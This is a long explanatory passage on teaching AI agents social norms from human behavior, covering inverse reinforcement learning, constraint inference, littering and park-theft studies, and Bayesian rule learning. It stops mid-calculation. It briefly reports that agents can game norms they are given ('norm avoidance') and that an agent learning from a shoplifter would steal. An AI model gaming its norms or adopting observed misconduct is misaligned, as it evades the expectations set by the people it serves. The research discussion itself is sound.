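# Learning Social and Ethical Norms from Human Behavior to Constrain AI Agents

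## What a norm is and how an agent could learn one by watching people

In artificial intelligence research on learning norms from observation, a machine works out a community's unwritten rules from human behavior and then follows them while doing its job. For example, the makers of a care robot might build it to carry meals and medicine in a home for the elderly and reward it for speed. On its first day, nobody has told it to keep to one side of the corridor, or to go around two residents who are talking instead of between them. Nor has anyone explained the queue at the dispensary, which is hard to recognize because half the people in it have sat down and remember who came before them. The staff handle all of this without thinking, and researchers propose that the robot could learn such rules by watching the staff.

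A norm is a group's shared standard for what behavior is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) compares a system of norms to a grammar because both tell people what is acceptable and nobody designed either. A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do, while an injunctive norm is what the group approves or disapproves of. The two can differ. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) gives the example of cheating, which is common even though few people would call it permissible.

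An agent that learns norms by watching people could easily mistake laws and personal preferences for norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) counts traffic laws as norms, alongside queuing and fairness, but it is useful to separate the two because all the drivers on a road can break a law while following a norm. A legislature can also repeal a law, but no one can repeal the norm against walking between two people in conversation. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but this is a personal preference because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the habit does not depend on whether they expect others to do the same.

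Physical limits cause more trouble because they leave the same trace in the data as norms do. Norms concern only actions that people control, and a recording does not show which actions those are. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car that never goes above 100 km/h and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s². The first limit comes from the law and the second from the engine, but their method for finding forbidden behavior treats both alike. They also tried the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. It correctly marked squares in the middle of the floor as forbidden, but also marked three where nothing stood. The output could have looked the same if the volunteers had been walking around people having a conversation.

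A norm that nobody visibly follows is even harder to learn by watching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Turnbull's 1972 account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that they would not have to share a kill. They still felt bound by a norm of sharing, so they avoided situations where it would apply. A machine with a camera would have recorded only solitary hunting and no sharing.

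### States, rewards and demonstrations

The technical vocabulary comes mostly from reinforcement learning, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard textbook definitions. A state is the agent's situation, including where the robot and the residents are and whether the robot is carrying a tray. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as stepping forward or waiting. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and it defines the goal. The robot might get 10 for delivering a meal and lose 1 for every step on the way.

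Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now is worth 10 × 0.9³ now, or about 7.3. With a factor of 0, only the next reward counts, while a factor of 1 weighs all future rewards equally. Reinforcement learning is a search by trial and error for a policy that collects as much discounted reward as possible. The agent receives only the rewards and has to work out from them which actions were correct.

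Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to infer the reward function that would explain someone's behavior. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions someone took in them. The demonstrator is the person or program whose behavior the agent learns from. Each time a camera records a nurse carrying a tray, it captures a demonstration, even if she didn't intend to teach anyone.

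Since the number of conceivable reward functions is enormous, researchers usually restrict the search to a simple form. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, use the common one, a sum of weights times features:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₙφₙ(s, a)

Here s is the state and a is the action. Each feature φ is a measurement that the designer picks in advance, such as whether a step passes between two people who are talking. Each weight w sets how much that feature matters and whether it is good or bad. The computer learns only the weights, so it will not learn a norm about something the designer did not include a feature for.

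To get from demonstrations to weights, the computer first adds up each feature along every demonstration, with discounting, and takes the average. These averages are the demonstrator's feature counts. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the total reward of any policy is just the weights times that policy's feature counts. This has a handy consequence, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) spells out. If the robot's policy produces the same feature counts as the staff, it earns the same reward as the staff under the staff's true weights, whatever those weights are. (This assumes that the true reward really is a weighted sum of the chosen features.)

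To see how the weights are learned, suppose there are three routes from the kitchen to a room, and the designer has chosen as features the number of steps taken and the number of steps that pass between people talking. The staff always take the detour, and there is no discounting.

| Route | Steps | Steps between talkers | Total reward, round 1 | Total reward, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | 2 | 2.8 | −3.8 |
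| Detour (staff) | 8 | 0 | 5.7 | −2.5 |
| Through the garden | 12 | 0 | 8.5 | −3.8 |

Gammelli and colleagues describe apprenticeship learning, a procedure that runs in rounds. The computer starts with any policy, such as the direct route. It then finds the weights that put the staff ahead of the robot by the widest margin, with a cap on the overall size of the weights so that the margin cannot be widened just by scaling them up. These weights are +0.71 per step and −0.71 per step between talkers. The first weight makes little sense, since it treats walking as good in itself because the staff walked further than the robot did. The computer then finds the best policy for those weights, which is the garden route.

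In round two, the weights must score the staff's route above both the direct route and the garden route. The resulting weights are −0.32 per step and −0.95 per step between talkers. The detour now scores highest, so the robot's feature counts equal the staff's and the procedure stops.

It has found weights that reproduce the behavior, but they may not be the staff's own. Any weights that penalize a step, and penalize a step between talkers more, would also have led to the detour. Even a reward of zero for everything would fit the behavior, though only trivially, because it makes every route equally good. Gammelli and colleagues call this problem reward ambiguity, and it matters as soon as the robot goes somewhere new.

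### Why not just write the rules down?

A designer who needed only one rule could write in a penalty for walking through conversations, and the agent would not have to learn the rule by watching people. But there are many such rules, and designers think of few of them before something goes wrong. Noothigattu and colleagues worry about agents that reach their goal in ways the community does not accept. They give the example of a film recommender for children. A parent may want it to avoid certain films even when recommending them would score well, and the score itself does not reflect that preference.

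Some experimental evidence suggests that task reward leaves norms out. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) tested language models and two reinforcement learning agents in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. One reinforcement learning agent maximized task reward alone. The other also earned reward for following three principles of human social norms, including making outcomes predictable. It did about as well as a language model working from the same principles, while the agent with task reward alone did worse. But the researchers wrote the extra reward terms themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent could have learned them by watching people.

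A different problem with written rules is that norms depend on context and keep changing. Olson and Forbus argue that encoding them all by hand is not feasible. Their example is an elder-care system that should not ask a woman about her husband if it knows he has just died. A hand-coded list of forbidden topics would need a new entry for her alone as soon as he died.

Still, written rules are transparent, Alcaraz argues, because people can inspect them and reason from them to what the agent ought to do. Their weakness is that they work poorly in large, uncertain environments. Learning from data works better in such environments but doesn't guarantee what the system has learned. Even an agent that has been given norms can game them, much as other agents game their rewards, a problem Alcaraz studies under the name "norm avoidance."

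A more practical reason to use demonstrations is safety. An agent has to make mistakes to learn by reinforcement, and in a corridor full of frail people those mistakes could hurt someone. The staff already walk up and down the corridor, so the agent can learn by watching them instead.

### Copying, inferring a reward, inferring a constraint

Suppose the robot has watched the staff on one floor and now has to work on another. Its behavior there depends on what it learned from the demonstrations.

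The simplest option is to copy the staff, which engineers call behavior cloning. The computer fits a policy that maps each recorded situation to the action the staff took. A robot that has learned to turn left at the linen cupboard has no guidance on a floor without one. Copying can also fail on the original floor when a small error puts the robot somewhere the staff never stood. It has no example for that spot, so its next error is likely to be bigger.

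Inferring a reward carries over better, because the robot learns what the staff were avoiding and can avoid it elsewhere. A third option is to infer a constraint, which is a limit the agent must respect while pursuing its goal. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) has a numerical example that fits the corridor well. The direct route earns 10, the detour earns 9, and the demonstrators always take the detour. Passing between the talkers may carry a penalty of, say, 1.5, which brings the direct route down to 8.5, or the space between them may be off limits. Both explanations fit everything the robot has seen.

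On the new floor the direct route still earns 10, but the detour is longer and earns only 8. The direct route is worth 8.5 after the penalty, so the robot with the penalty walks straight through the conversation, while the robot with the constraint takes the detour.

Constraints are probably the right way to represent some norms. But the staff might have cut through too, with an apology, if the detour had been long enough. In that case a penalty would be the better model, and a constraint would send the robot on a long detour that the staff would not take. Demonstrations from the first floor cannot settle this, because the detour there was always short. Liu and colleagues describe a middle way. A hard constraint allows no avoidable violation, whereas a soft one limits the average amount of violation and so leaves room for an occasional one.

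Constraint inference also usually assumes that the task reward is known, and even then many constraints fit the same demonstrations. The most extreme candidate forbids everything the staff did not do, so Scobee and Sastry add small constraints one at a time and stop when another would improve the fit only slightly. Their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. If one nurse runs between two residents to reach someone who has fallen, the method cannot learn a rule against doing so. This requirement is hard to meet for norms, which people break all the time and often for good reasons.

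### What a builder has to decide

The builder of the care robot first has to decide which kind of norm it should learn. If the staff all take a shortcut through the dining room and the residents all resent it, a robot that follows the descriptive norm would take the shortcut, while one that follows the injunctive norm would avoid it. The choice affects which evidence is suitable. Recordings of people walking show what people do, while a frown, a reprimand or a plain statement is better evidence of what they approve of.

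Designers must also decide whose behavior the robot learns from. Gammelli and colleagues list "who is the expert?" among the basic design questions for any system that imitates, and in a care home the day staff, the night staff and the residents may well have different habits. The robot must then combine the learned norm with its job of delivering lunch. Designers could add the norm as a penalty or a constraint, or the robot could switch between two policies, as Noothigattu and colleagues' agent did in the video game Pac-Man.

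Finally, the builder needs to test whether the robot has learned the norm, and taking the detour on the floor where it trained is only weak evidence that it has. The test should be strict because *NormGym* (2026), a testbed for agents built on language models, found that current agents learned unfamiliar norms only from their own violations and failed to learn from what others around them did.

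## What people do and what people approve of

Psychologists had argued for years about whether norms explain much of what people do. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) attributed part of the confusion to researchers using "norm" for both descriptive norms (what people do) and injunctive norms (what people approve of). They also claimed that either kind influences people mainly when something draws their attention to it. They tested these ideas on littering, which is still common in some places even though almost everyone disapproves of it.

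In the first experiment, 139 people returned to their cars in a hospital parking garage and found a large handbill under the windshield wiper. There were no bins, so they could take it with them or drop it. The experimenters had either cleaned the floor or covered it with wrappers, cigarette butts and paper cups. On the way to the car, each person met an accomplice of the experimenters, who either dropped a handbill in plain view or walked past. A later experiment with 127 people in a hospital garage compared scattered litter with litter swept into three piles.

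| Experiment | State of the floor | Littered after accomplice walked past | Littered after accomplice dropped a handbill |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Clean | 14% | 6% |
| First | Scattered litter | 32% | 54% |
| Later | Scattered litter | 33% | 45% |
| Later | Litter in piles | 29% | 18% |

Simply copying the accomplice would have increased littering on the clean floor too, but littering there fell from 14% to 6%. Cialdini and colleagues think the falling handbill made people look at the floor and notice what everyone else had done. The drop was too small to be statistically significant, so they tried again with 484 residents of a college dormitory and a piece of watermelon rind. With the rind lying on an otherwise clean floor, littering fell from 10.7% to 3.6%. But a replication by Bergquist and colleagues (2021) found that even one piece of litter could lead people to litter. It is therefore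 safer to conclude only that people litter more where others already have.

The researchers got the idea for the piles from a windy day during the first experiment, when the wind blew the litter into a neat line against a wall. Almost nobody littered on the dirty floor that day, because it looked as if someone had swept it. When the researchers swept the litter into piles themselves, 18% of people littered after seeing the accomplice do it, compared with 45% when the litter was scattered. People apparently saw the piles as a sign that someone disapproved of littering. A machine that counted pieces of litter would have found no difference between the two floors.

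Because these were field experiments, nobody could check what people were paying attention to. The rind might have reminded the residents that littering is wrong instead of showing them that it was rare. A 1993 follow-up, *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, found that reminders of disapproval reduced littering in both clean and dirty places, while drawing attention to what others did had a much less general effect.

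### Four signs in a national park

Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, applied the distinction at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where visitors were stealing fossilized wood. Prominent signs put the losses at 14 tons a year. The researchers suspected that such warnings make theft look normal.

Over five weekends, the researchers laid marked pieces of wood along three paths, 20 pieces at a time, and put one of four signs at the start of each path. The wood had been stolen from the park and mailed back by visitors. The study covered 2,655 visitors.

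| Wording of the sign | Norm | Share of pieces stolen |
|---|---|---|
| "Many past visitors have removed the petrified wood from the park" | Descriptive | 7.92% |
| "Please leave petrified wood in the park" | Injunctive | 5.33% |
| "The vast majority of past visitors have left the petrified wood in the park" | Descriptive | 5.00% |
| "Please don't remove the petrified wood from the park" | Injunctive | 1.67% |

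The counts behind these percentages are small. Visitors took 19 of 240 pieces with the worst sign in place and 5 of 300 with the best. The two requests were for the same thing, yet one did significantly better than the other, so wording and pictures matter as well as the kind of norm. The best sign showed a thief's hand under a red circle and bar. Every path had a sign, so the study cannot show whether the worst one led to more theft than no sign would have.

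### Bicchieri's two expectations

In *The Grammar of Society* (2005), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that a social norm exists in a group when enough people know of a rule and would prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an "empirical expectation") and that enough others think they ought to follow it, and perhaps will punish them if they don't (a "normative expectation").

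In the care home from the previous section, a resident waits her turn at the dispensary because the others wait and because they would mind if she pushed in. If everyone else started pushing in, she might well do the same, even though she still thought queuing was right. A norm can therefore exist even when few people follow it, because people would follow it again if others did.

This is a problem for a robot with a camera, because it can't see people's expectations. The best way to find out which expectation is affecting behavior is to change one and see whether the behavior changes. Cialdini and colleagues could do that with litter and a broom, but a robot that only watches can't run such an experiment.

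### From "is" to "ought"

People who learn norms by watching also have trouble separating what others do from what others approve of. Schmidt and colleagues (2016) found in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* that three-year-olds treated what an adult did as what one ought to do, even though the adult had given no hint of a rule. The children then enforced the rule they had inferred on others who broke it.

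Older children do something similar with groups. Roberts, Gelman and Ho invented two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, and asked people to judge individuals such as a Hibble who played with Glerk toys. The University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be* reports that children from 4 to 13 thought it was bad to differ from one's own group. The tendency weakened with age, and adults did not show it. Heyes (2023) reports in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that children who disapproved of someone for listening to music unusual in their group gave reasons like "that's not allowed."

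In other settings, though, adults do draw moral conclusions from how common a behavior is. Lindström and colleagues (2018) call this the "common is moral" heuristic, because people in their experiments judged both selfish and generous acts to be more moral when they were common. Lindström suggested in a Karolinska Institutet announcement (2017) that this could explain why moral attitudes change over time. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2023) found that people inferred approval from commonness and commonness from approval, and tended to confuse the two when recalling them.

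Heyes also describes an experiment in which adults learned about an imaginary hunting tool called a stagnar. They saw stagnars of various lengths and learned how well each one worked. Their idea of a normal stagnar depended on both which lengths they had seen most often and which ones worked well.

It is less clear that commonness can make people accept something they already think is bad. In *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences*, people found acts more acceptable when more individuals did them, but when good, bad and neutral acts were analyzed separately, the effect was significant only for the neutral ones. However, *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* found that among more than 35,000 people in 31 countries, those who thought a questionable behavior such as cheating on taxes was frequent tended to find it more justified. The influence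 could also run the other way, since someone who sees nothing wrong with cheating on taxes may assume that everyone does it.

Tworek and Cimpian trace the habit of seeing common behavior as good to the way people explain things. Most people, when asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day, will think of a feature of roses, such as their beauty, before they think of history or advertising. If people give roses because roses are beautiful, giving them seems good.

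The habit also has some merit, because common behavior is usually acceptable. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 kinds of everyday behavior. How common people thought a behavior was correlated at 0.84 with how appropriate they thought it was, so perceived commonness accounts for about 71% of the variation in approval. The researchers acknowledge that some of this correlation may come from the "common is moral" heuristic itself. Still, a machine that does whatever is common would probably behave acceptably most of the time.

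### What an imitator gets wrong

| | Most people approve | Most people disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Waiting in line for a bus: the imitator waits too | Leaving dirty cups in the office sink: the imitator leaves its cups there too |
| Rare | Picking up a stranger's litter: the imitator walks past it | Pushing to the front of the line: the imitator rarely does it |

The failure with the cups is obvious, and the same problem comes up on a larger scale in the European dispute over speeding by driver-assistance software. The failure with the litter is easier to miss, because nobody complains about a robot that walks past litter just as people do.

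Even the imitator's good behavior at the bus stop is fragile. It seldom pushes in because people seldom do, which is also why it seldom walks backward. If 2 people in 100 push in, an agent that copies people's frequencies exactly will push in 2 times in 100. If its designers then add a large reward for arriving early, it may push in more often, because it hasn't learned that pushing in is worse than walking backward. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, point out that demonstrations don't necessarily capture how important it is *not* to do something.

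One remedy is to record how common a behavior is separately from whether people approve of it. Olson and Forbus built a program with one slot for how often a behavior happens and another for whether it is obligatory, optional or forbidden. But the program learns from sentences, and their wording shows which slot to fill. "People never eat on the bus" is about frequency, while "You should not eat on the bus" is about permission. Video of bus passengers would help the program record only how often they eat, not whether they are allowed to.

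### Eighty speeding drivers

Suppose a camera records 100 drivers on a road and 80 of them exceed the speed limit. The limit is a law, but do the drivers also have a norm against breaking it? Perhaps there is no such norm, or perhaps there is one and most people break it. Say the builder of a self-driving car starts out thinking that these are equally likely. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a norm once the data are in:

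P(norm | data) = P(data | norm) × P(norm) / [P(data | norm) × P(norm) + P(data | no norm) × P(no norm)]

The builder does not know what share of drivers would speed if there were a norm, so treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Averaged over all those shares, every count of speeders from 0 to 100 is equally likely too, and the chance of seeing exactly 80 is 1/101. The builder does not know the share without a norm either, since some people drive slowly to save fuel or because they are in no hurry. If every share is again equally likely, the chance of 80 speeders is also 1/101:

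P(norm | 80 of 100) = (1/101 × 0.5) / (1/101 × 0.5 + 1/101 × 0.5) = 0.5

So the builder has learned nothing about the norm. Recording 1,000 drivers and finding 800 speeders would not help, because that result has a 1/1,001 chance whichever norm holds.

One could object that more people would speed without a norm. Suppose the share of drivers who speed without a norm is equally likely to be any value from 50% to 100%. The chance of 80 speeders without a norm then roughly doubles to 2/101, and the probability of a norm falls to about one third. That is some evidence against a norm, but recording more drivers who speed at the same rate would barely add to it.

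A builder who assumes that people mostly obey norms will get a far more confident answer. If the builder assumes that 20% of drivers speed where there is a norm against it and 80% where there is none, the same recording favors "no norm" by a factor of 4⁶⁰, or about 10³⁶. Almost all of that confidence comes from the assumption about obedience, which the recording does not test.

Suppose the camera also catches one driver speeding past another, who flashes their headlights in annoyance. Say that speeding draws a visible reaction 30% of the time where there is a norm and 2% of the time where there isn't, since people also flash their lights for other reasons. Starting again from 50%, the probability of a norm becomes 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02), or about 94%. This one reaction gives the builder stronger evidence than the speeds of 1,000 drivers, which is why learning from sanctions is attractive. But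 if the 2% were 15%, the same flash would raise the probability only to 67%.

A single violation that draws no reaction lowers the probability from 50% to 42%. Silence can be hard to interpret. In an example from Olson and Forbus, a child on a first visit to a steakhouse sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor, looks around, and sees that nobody objects. Throwing shells is evidently allowed, but the child can't tell whether it is required. Olson and Forbus use a form of probability that can assign belief to "obligatory or optional" as a pair, without dividing it between the two.

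### Learning from a shoplifter

Watching behavior, including reactions like these, may not be enough for an agent to learn right from wrong. Stuart Russell and others had suggested inverse reinforcement learning as a way to give machines human values, but *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) argues that it cannot do this by itself. The method can find rewards that explain bad behavior as easily as rewards that explain good behavior.

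The paper gives the example of an agent in a shop with $50. A trinket costs $30 and is worth $60 to the agent, so buying it brings a gain of 30. The agent could also walk out without paying, which is worth 60, minus a penalty of 100 if it is caught. Ignoring a tiny penalty for time spent in the shop, stealing has a higher expected value than buying whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30%. At 10%, for instance, stealing is worth 50 on average.

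An agent that learns from these rewards will steal, and so will a second agent that infers its rewards by watching the first. The second agent may have correctly identified what the first wanted, but judging the shoplifting to be wrong also requires a standard that people ought to pay. Philosophers since David Hume have doubted that facts about what people do can supply such a standard on their own.

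Arnold and colleagues also want an agent to be able to account for its actions. People expect that someone standing in line can say they are waiting for a ticket, and can explain how a line works if another person pushes in. An agent with only an inferred reward has no explicit rule that it can cite or that its designers can correct.

Some norms also depend on what happened earlier, which a reward based only on the current situation cannot capture. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) tested this with a simulated care robot in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*. The robot had to give care only if the patient's most recent signal was consent, but its description of the current situation no longer included that signal after the moment had passed. After inverse reinforcement learning, it did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of steps in every trial. Designers could fix this by adding the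 last signal to the description, but Kasenberg and colleagues argue that anyone who knows what to add practically knows the norm already.

Arnold and colleagues prefer to write norms as explicit logical statements, which an agent can learn from instruction or infer from behavior. This helps with memory, but it does not solve the problem in the shop, because an agent that infers norms from shoplifters will learn an explicit norm of not paying. They say that bad examples are a problem for any system that learns morality by observation. Al Nahian and colleagues set a more modest goal, which they describe as a kind of "descriptive ethics." Their agent is meant to match the norms of a particular group of people, whether or not that group is right.

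The best reply to the objection is that stated rules are also incomplete, and people's conduct shows much of what they leave out. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a fire hydrant during a drought, when there are emergency limits on water use. A written limit might not mention burning houses or children who want to cool off. If the neighbors open the hydrant for a fire but keep it shut on hot afternoons, an observer can infer that saving a house comes before saving water, which comes before play. Arnold and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that programming all of morality by hand is unworkable, and say that the order in which people do things shows which norm they put first.

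Video of an action alone may not show whether it is a violation of a norm or an accepted exception. During a drought, one person might open a hydrant to wash a car and another to put out a fire. Both are using water, and counting how often each happens will not show which use the neighbors accept. Seeing the neighbors shout at the person washing the car would help, because it would show that they disapprove.

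## Inferring a rule from people's choices

A program that learns norms from behavior can store them as penalties or as explicit rules. A penalty can be a negative weight, such as one on steps between two people who are talking. Noothigattu and colleagues' Pac-Man agent learned weights of this sort. An explicit rule, such as "if two people are talking, do not step between them," is stored in a logical language.

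A rule doesn't have to be absolute, since a designer can set a penalty for breaking it. A rule is useful mainly because people can read it and dispute it, whereas a penalty without a stated rule is one number among many.

### Penalties that depend on context

A fixed penalty works poorly when a norm applies only some of the time. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a household robot that can enter the kitchen freely but should respect privacy at the door of a bathroom that may be occupied. A designer could add every relevant circumstance to the state description, but the number of states would grow quickly. At a party with five guests who each may or may not want a drink, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations for every place the robot could stand.

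Guo and colleagues separate the robot's own state, s, from the context, c. The context consists of circumstances that affect which norms apply but that the robot cannot influence. Each norm has its own reward function, and so does the task. An activation function, g, looks at the state and the context and gives each reward function a score. The scores are never negative and always add up to 1. The robot then acts on the weighted sum:

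R(s, c) = g₀(s, c)R₀(s) + g₁(s, c)R₁(s) + … + gₖ(s, c)Rₖ(s)

Suppose a robot has to fetch a towel from the bathroom. Going in is worth 10 under the task's reward function, R₀, and −20 under the privacy norm's reward function, R₁. If someone may be inside, the scores might be 0.4 for the task and 0.6 for privacy. Going in is then worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8, so the robot stays out. If the bathroom is empty, the scores might be 0.95 and 0.05, which makes going in worth 8.5, so the robot goes in.

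The program learns the reward weights and the activation function together, adjusting them step by step to make the recorded actions more probable. It assumes that demonstrators usually choose good actions but sometimes make mistakes, and that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ). Here Q is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking the action, and β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the best one.

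This separation multiplies the computation in each round only by the number of norms. Adding the 32 combinations to the state would multiply it by 1,024, because the computation grows with the square of the number of states.

Guo and colleagues tried the method in two simulations. A program provided 500 demonstrations for each. In the first, a robot waiter crossed a room to the kitchen and was supposed to visit guests who wanted something and keep away from the rest. In the second, a supply car followed a faster marathon runner. It was supposed to meet the runner at a supply point if the runner took a break there, and otherwise stay away.

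The waiter approached everyone at first but ended up behaving like the demonstrator. The car eventually helped as often as the demonstrator and rarely got in the way. Three older forms of inverse reinforcement learning also learned to help when there was only one guest or supply point, although two of them did not get better at leaving the runner alone. Their running time grew exponentially with the number of guests, while the new method's grew linearly. The fastest older method was still faster than the new one at the sizes tested, but with five supply points it failed to learn when the runner wanted to be left alone.

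These are modest tests of norm learning, because bringing drinks to guests who want them is closer to a waiter's duty than to a social norm, and real people are less consistent than a program. The method also assumes that the robot's actions never change the context. But a care robot with a noisy motor could wake a sleeping resident, and different norms would then apply.

### Choosing from a list of candidate rules

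In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) start with a list of possible rules and work out which ones a community follows. Their simulated agents eat apples, which regrow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own land and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian."

The list has 68 candidates, which a program generated by combining a few building blocks, such as whether a square holds an apple, who owns the square and how dirty the river is. There are 31 prohibitions, including one against stepping onto a square with an apple on someone else's land. The other 37 are obligations, which have a trigger and a deadline. For example, once the river is more than 30% dirty, an agent that looks like a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

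The learner starts each candidate rule at a probability of 5%. It assumes that everyone knows and shares the same norms and also pursues their own interests. If an agent passes up something it wants, the learner counts this as evidence for a rule, and it can combine this evidence across the whole community. After each action, the learner updates every rule's probability using Bayes' theorem.

For example, an agent standing next to an apple on a neighbor's land can take it or walk on. In the simulation, an apple is worth 1 and breaking a prohibition carries a penalty of 1. The calculation below ignores the small penalty for moving and anything that happens later, and uses the same model of imperfect choice as before, with β = 1.

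Without a rule against theft, taking the apple is worth 1 and walking on is worth 0, so the agent walks on with probability e⁰/(e⁰ + e¹), or about 27%. With the rule, both options are worth 0 and it walks on half the time. Each agent that walks on therefore multiplies the odds of the rule by 0.50/0.27, or about 1.86. Starting from 5%, the probability of the rule rises to 9% after one such observation and to 96% after ten, just above the 95% at which the learner starts to obey. An agent that takes the apple multiplies the odds by 0.68, so an occasional theft does not rule out the norm, whereas a single theft would rule it out under Scobee and Sastry's method.

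Oldenburg and Tan's learner does better than the builder who recorded speeding drivers because it has access to everyone's preferences. A robot in a care home would have to guess them, since a resident who walks past a plate of cookies may be following a rule or may not be hungry. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses this problem by sorting demonstrators into groups with different preferences and learning those preferences along with the constraints that all the groups share.

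There are 2⁶⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁰) possible sets of rules, too many to compare, so the program updates each rule as if it were the only one. In the main experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps. Oldenburg and Tan ran each condition 13 times.

| Rules the community followed | Share of them learned by step 75 | Share of them learned by step 300 | Share of learned rules that were real, step 75 | Share of learned rules that were real, step 300 |
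|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 57% | 15% | 6% |
| 3 | 37% | 83% | 24% | 18% |
| 5 | 25% | 83% | 47% | 32% |

With five rules in force, the learner found about four of them in 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions. But it also inferred roughly nine rules that nobody was following. Some were near-copies of real ones. A cleaner who has to act when the river is 30% dirty also has to act when it is 40% dirty, and since the program updates each rule separately, the same behavior counts as evidence for both. Others came from situations that the agents avoided. The cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so the learner inferred that nobody may move when it is more than 55% dirty.

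The learner also tended to miss a real obligation. Farmers were supposed to pay their cleaner in apples, but they had to chase the cleaner to pay. Because payment was difficult, the learner often inferred that no such rule existed, and after 300 steps it gave the rule an average probability of only 40%.

Oldenburg and Tan also tested whether norms survive when old agents die and novices replace them. A prohibition against eating too many apples was passed on even when agents lived for 50 steps. Obligations died out even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because each one applied to only two of the six agents, so novices had few examples to watch. In another experiment, three agents that started with no norms converged on some because each took the others' behavior as evidence of existing norms. Many of these norms were useless, such as a ban on moving while facing east. Agents that expect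 shared norms can evidently help to create them, which is a reason for caution about putting several such robots in one building.

Language models seem to learn much less from other people's good behavior. In *NormGym*, one model kept a false belief about a norm while other agents made 173 moves that contradicted it.

### Exceptions and obligations

Drivers stay on the road, but most would leave it briefly to get around a large hole. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) describes a program that can learn norms of this kind. It first learns by trial and error how to reach a goal, then looks for an action that seems best but that the demonstrators never took. From such actions it generalizes to a readable rule, such as "a move is invalid if it leads off the road." The program then adds a penalty for breaking the rule to the agent's reward and repeats the process. In a traffic simulation, it learned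 to stay on the road and to wait at red lights.

Deane and Ray then added a pothole. A car with an absolute rule about staying on the road would have been stuck in front of it. Symplex gives newer rules larger penalties, so the new rule against driving into the pothole outweighed the old one and the car went around. A person can also steer the program toward an exception when it proposes a rule.

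Deane and Ray report no numerical results, and ranking norms by how recently they were learned is crude. A care robot that learned in its first week not to bump into people, and in its second to knock on doors, would treat failing to knock as worse than bumping into someone.

*Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) describes a much stricter learner for a simulated supermarket. If every demonstrator who reached a given state took the same action there, the learner treats that action as obligatory. If they took different actions, it permits all of them. It forbids any action that no demonstrator took in that state.

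The program found a single obligatory action for 278 (80%) of the 349 squares where the agent had something to learn on the way to the shopping baskets. With so few choices left, the agent reached the baskets almost every time from the start of training. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent needed about 1,500 rounds to do so reliably.

That comparison makes the rule learner look better than it should, because its 1,000 demonstrations came from an agent that had trained for 2,500 rounds with a penalty for every violation, so somebody had written the norms down beforehand. Most of the 278 "obligations" probably just describe the quickest way to the baskets. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action their program classifies as obligatory may only be the best one available.

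They also looked for obligations that apply to a whole shopping trip. The program took two trips with different shopping lists, found the places that both shoppers had passed through and checked what had changed between one place and the next. Both shoppers had no basket before a certain point and had one afterward, so the program inferred that a shopper must get a basket at some point. It inferred in the same way that shoppers must put something in the basket, pay and leave. An agent with these rules could explain that it had to pay before leaving, the sort of answer Arnold and colleagues want. But the program cannot tell that people object when a shopper leaves without paying and don't mind when a shopper buys nothing.

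### How broad is the rule?

A learner with clear examples of forbidden behavior still has to decide how much the rule covers. The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that people do this by a kind of statistical reasoning, both in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) and in his book *Rational Rules* (2021). The account relies on the "size principle": when several rules fit the examples, each new example favors the rule that covers the fewest cases.

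Say the care home's menu has 12 items, of which 4 are hot. The lounge may have a narrow rule against hot food and drink or a broad rule against all food and drink. The robot hears the staff correct three people, who have brought in tea, coffee and soup. If each example is a random draw from whatever the rule forbids, the narrow rule gives each one a probability of 1/4 and the broad rule gives it 1/12. For three examples, the ratio is:

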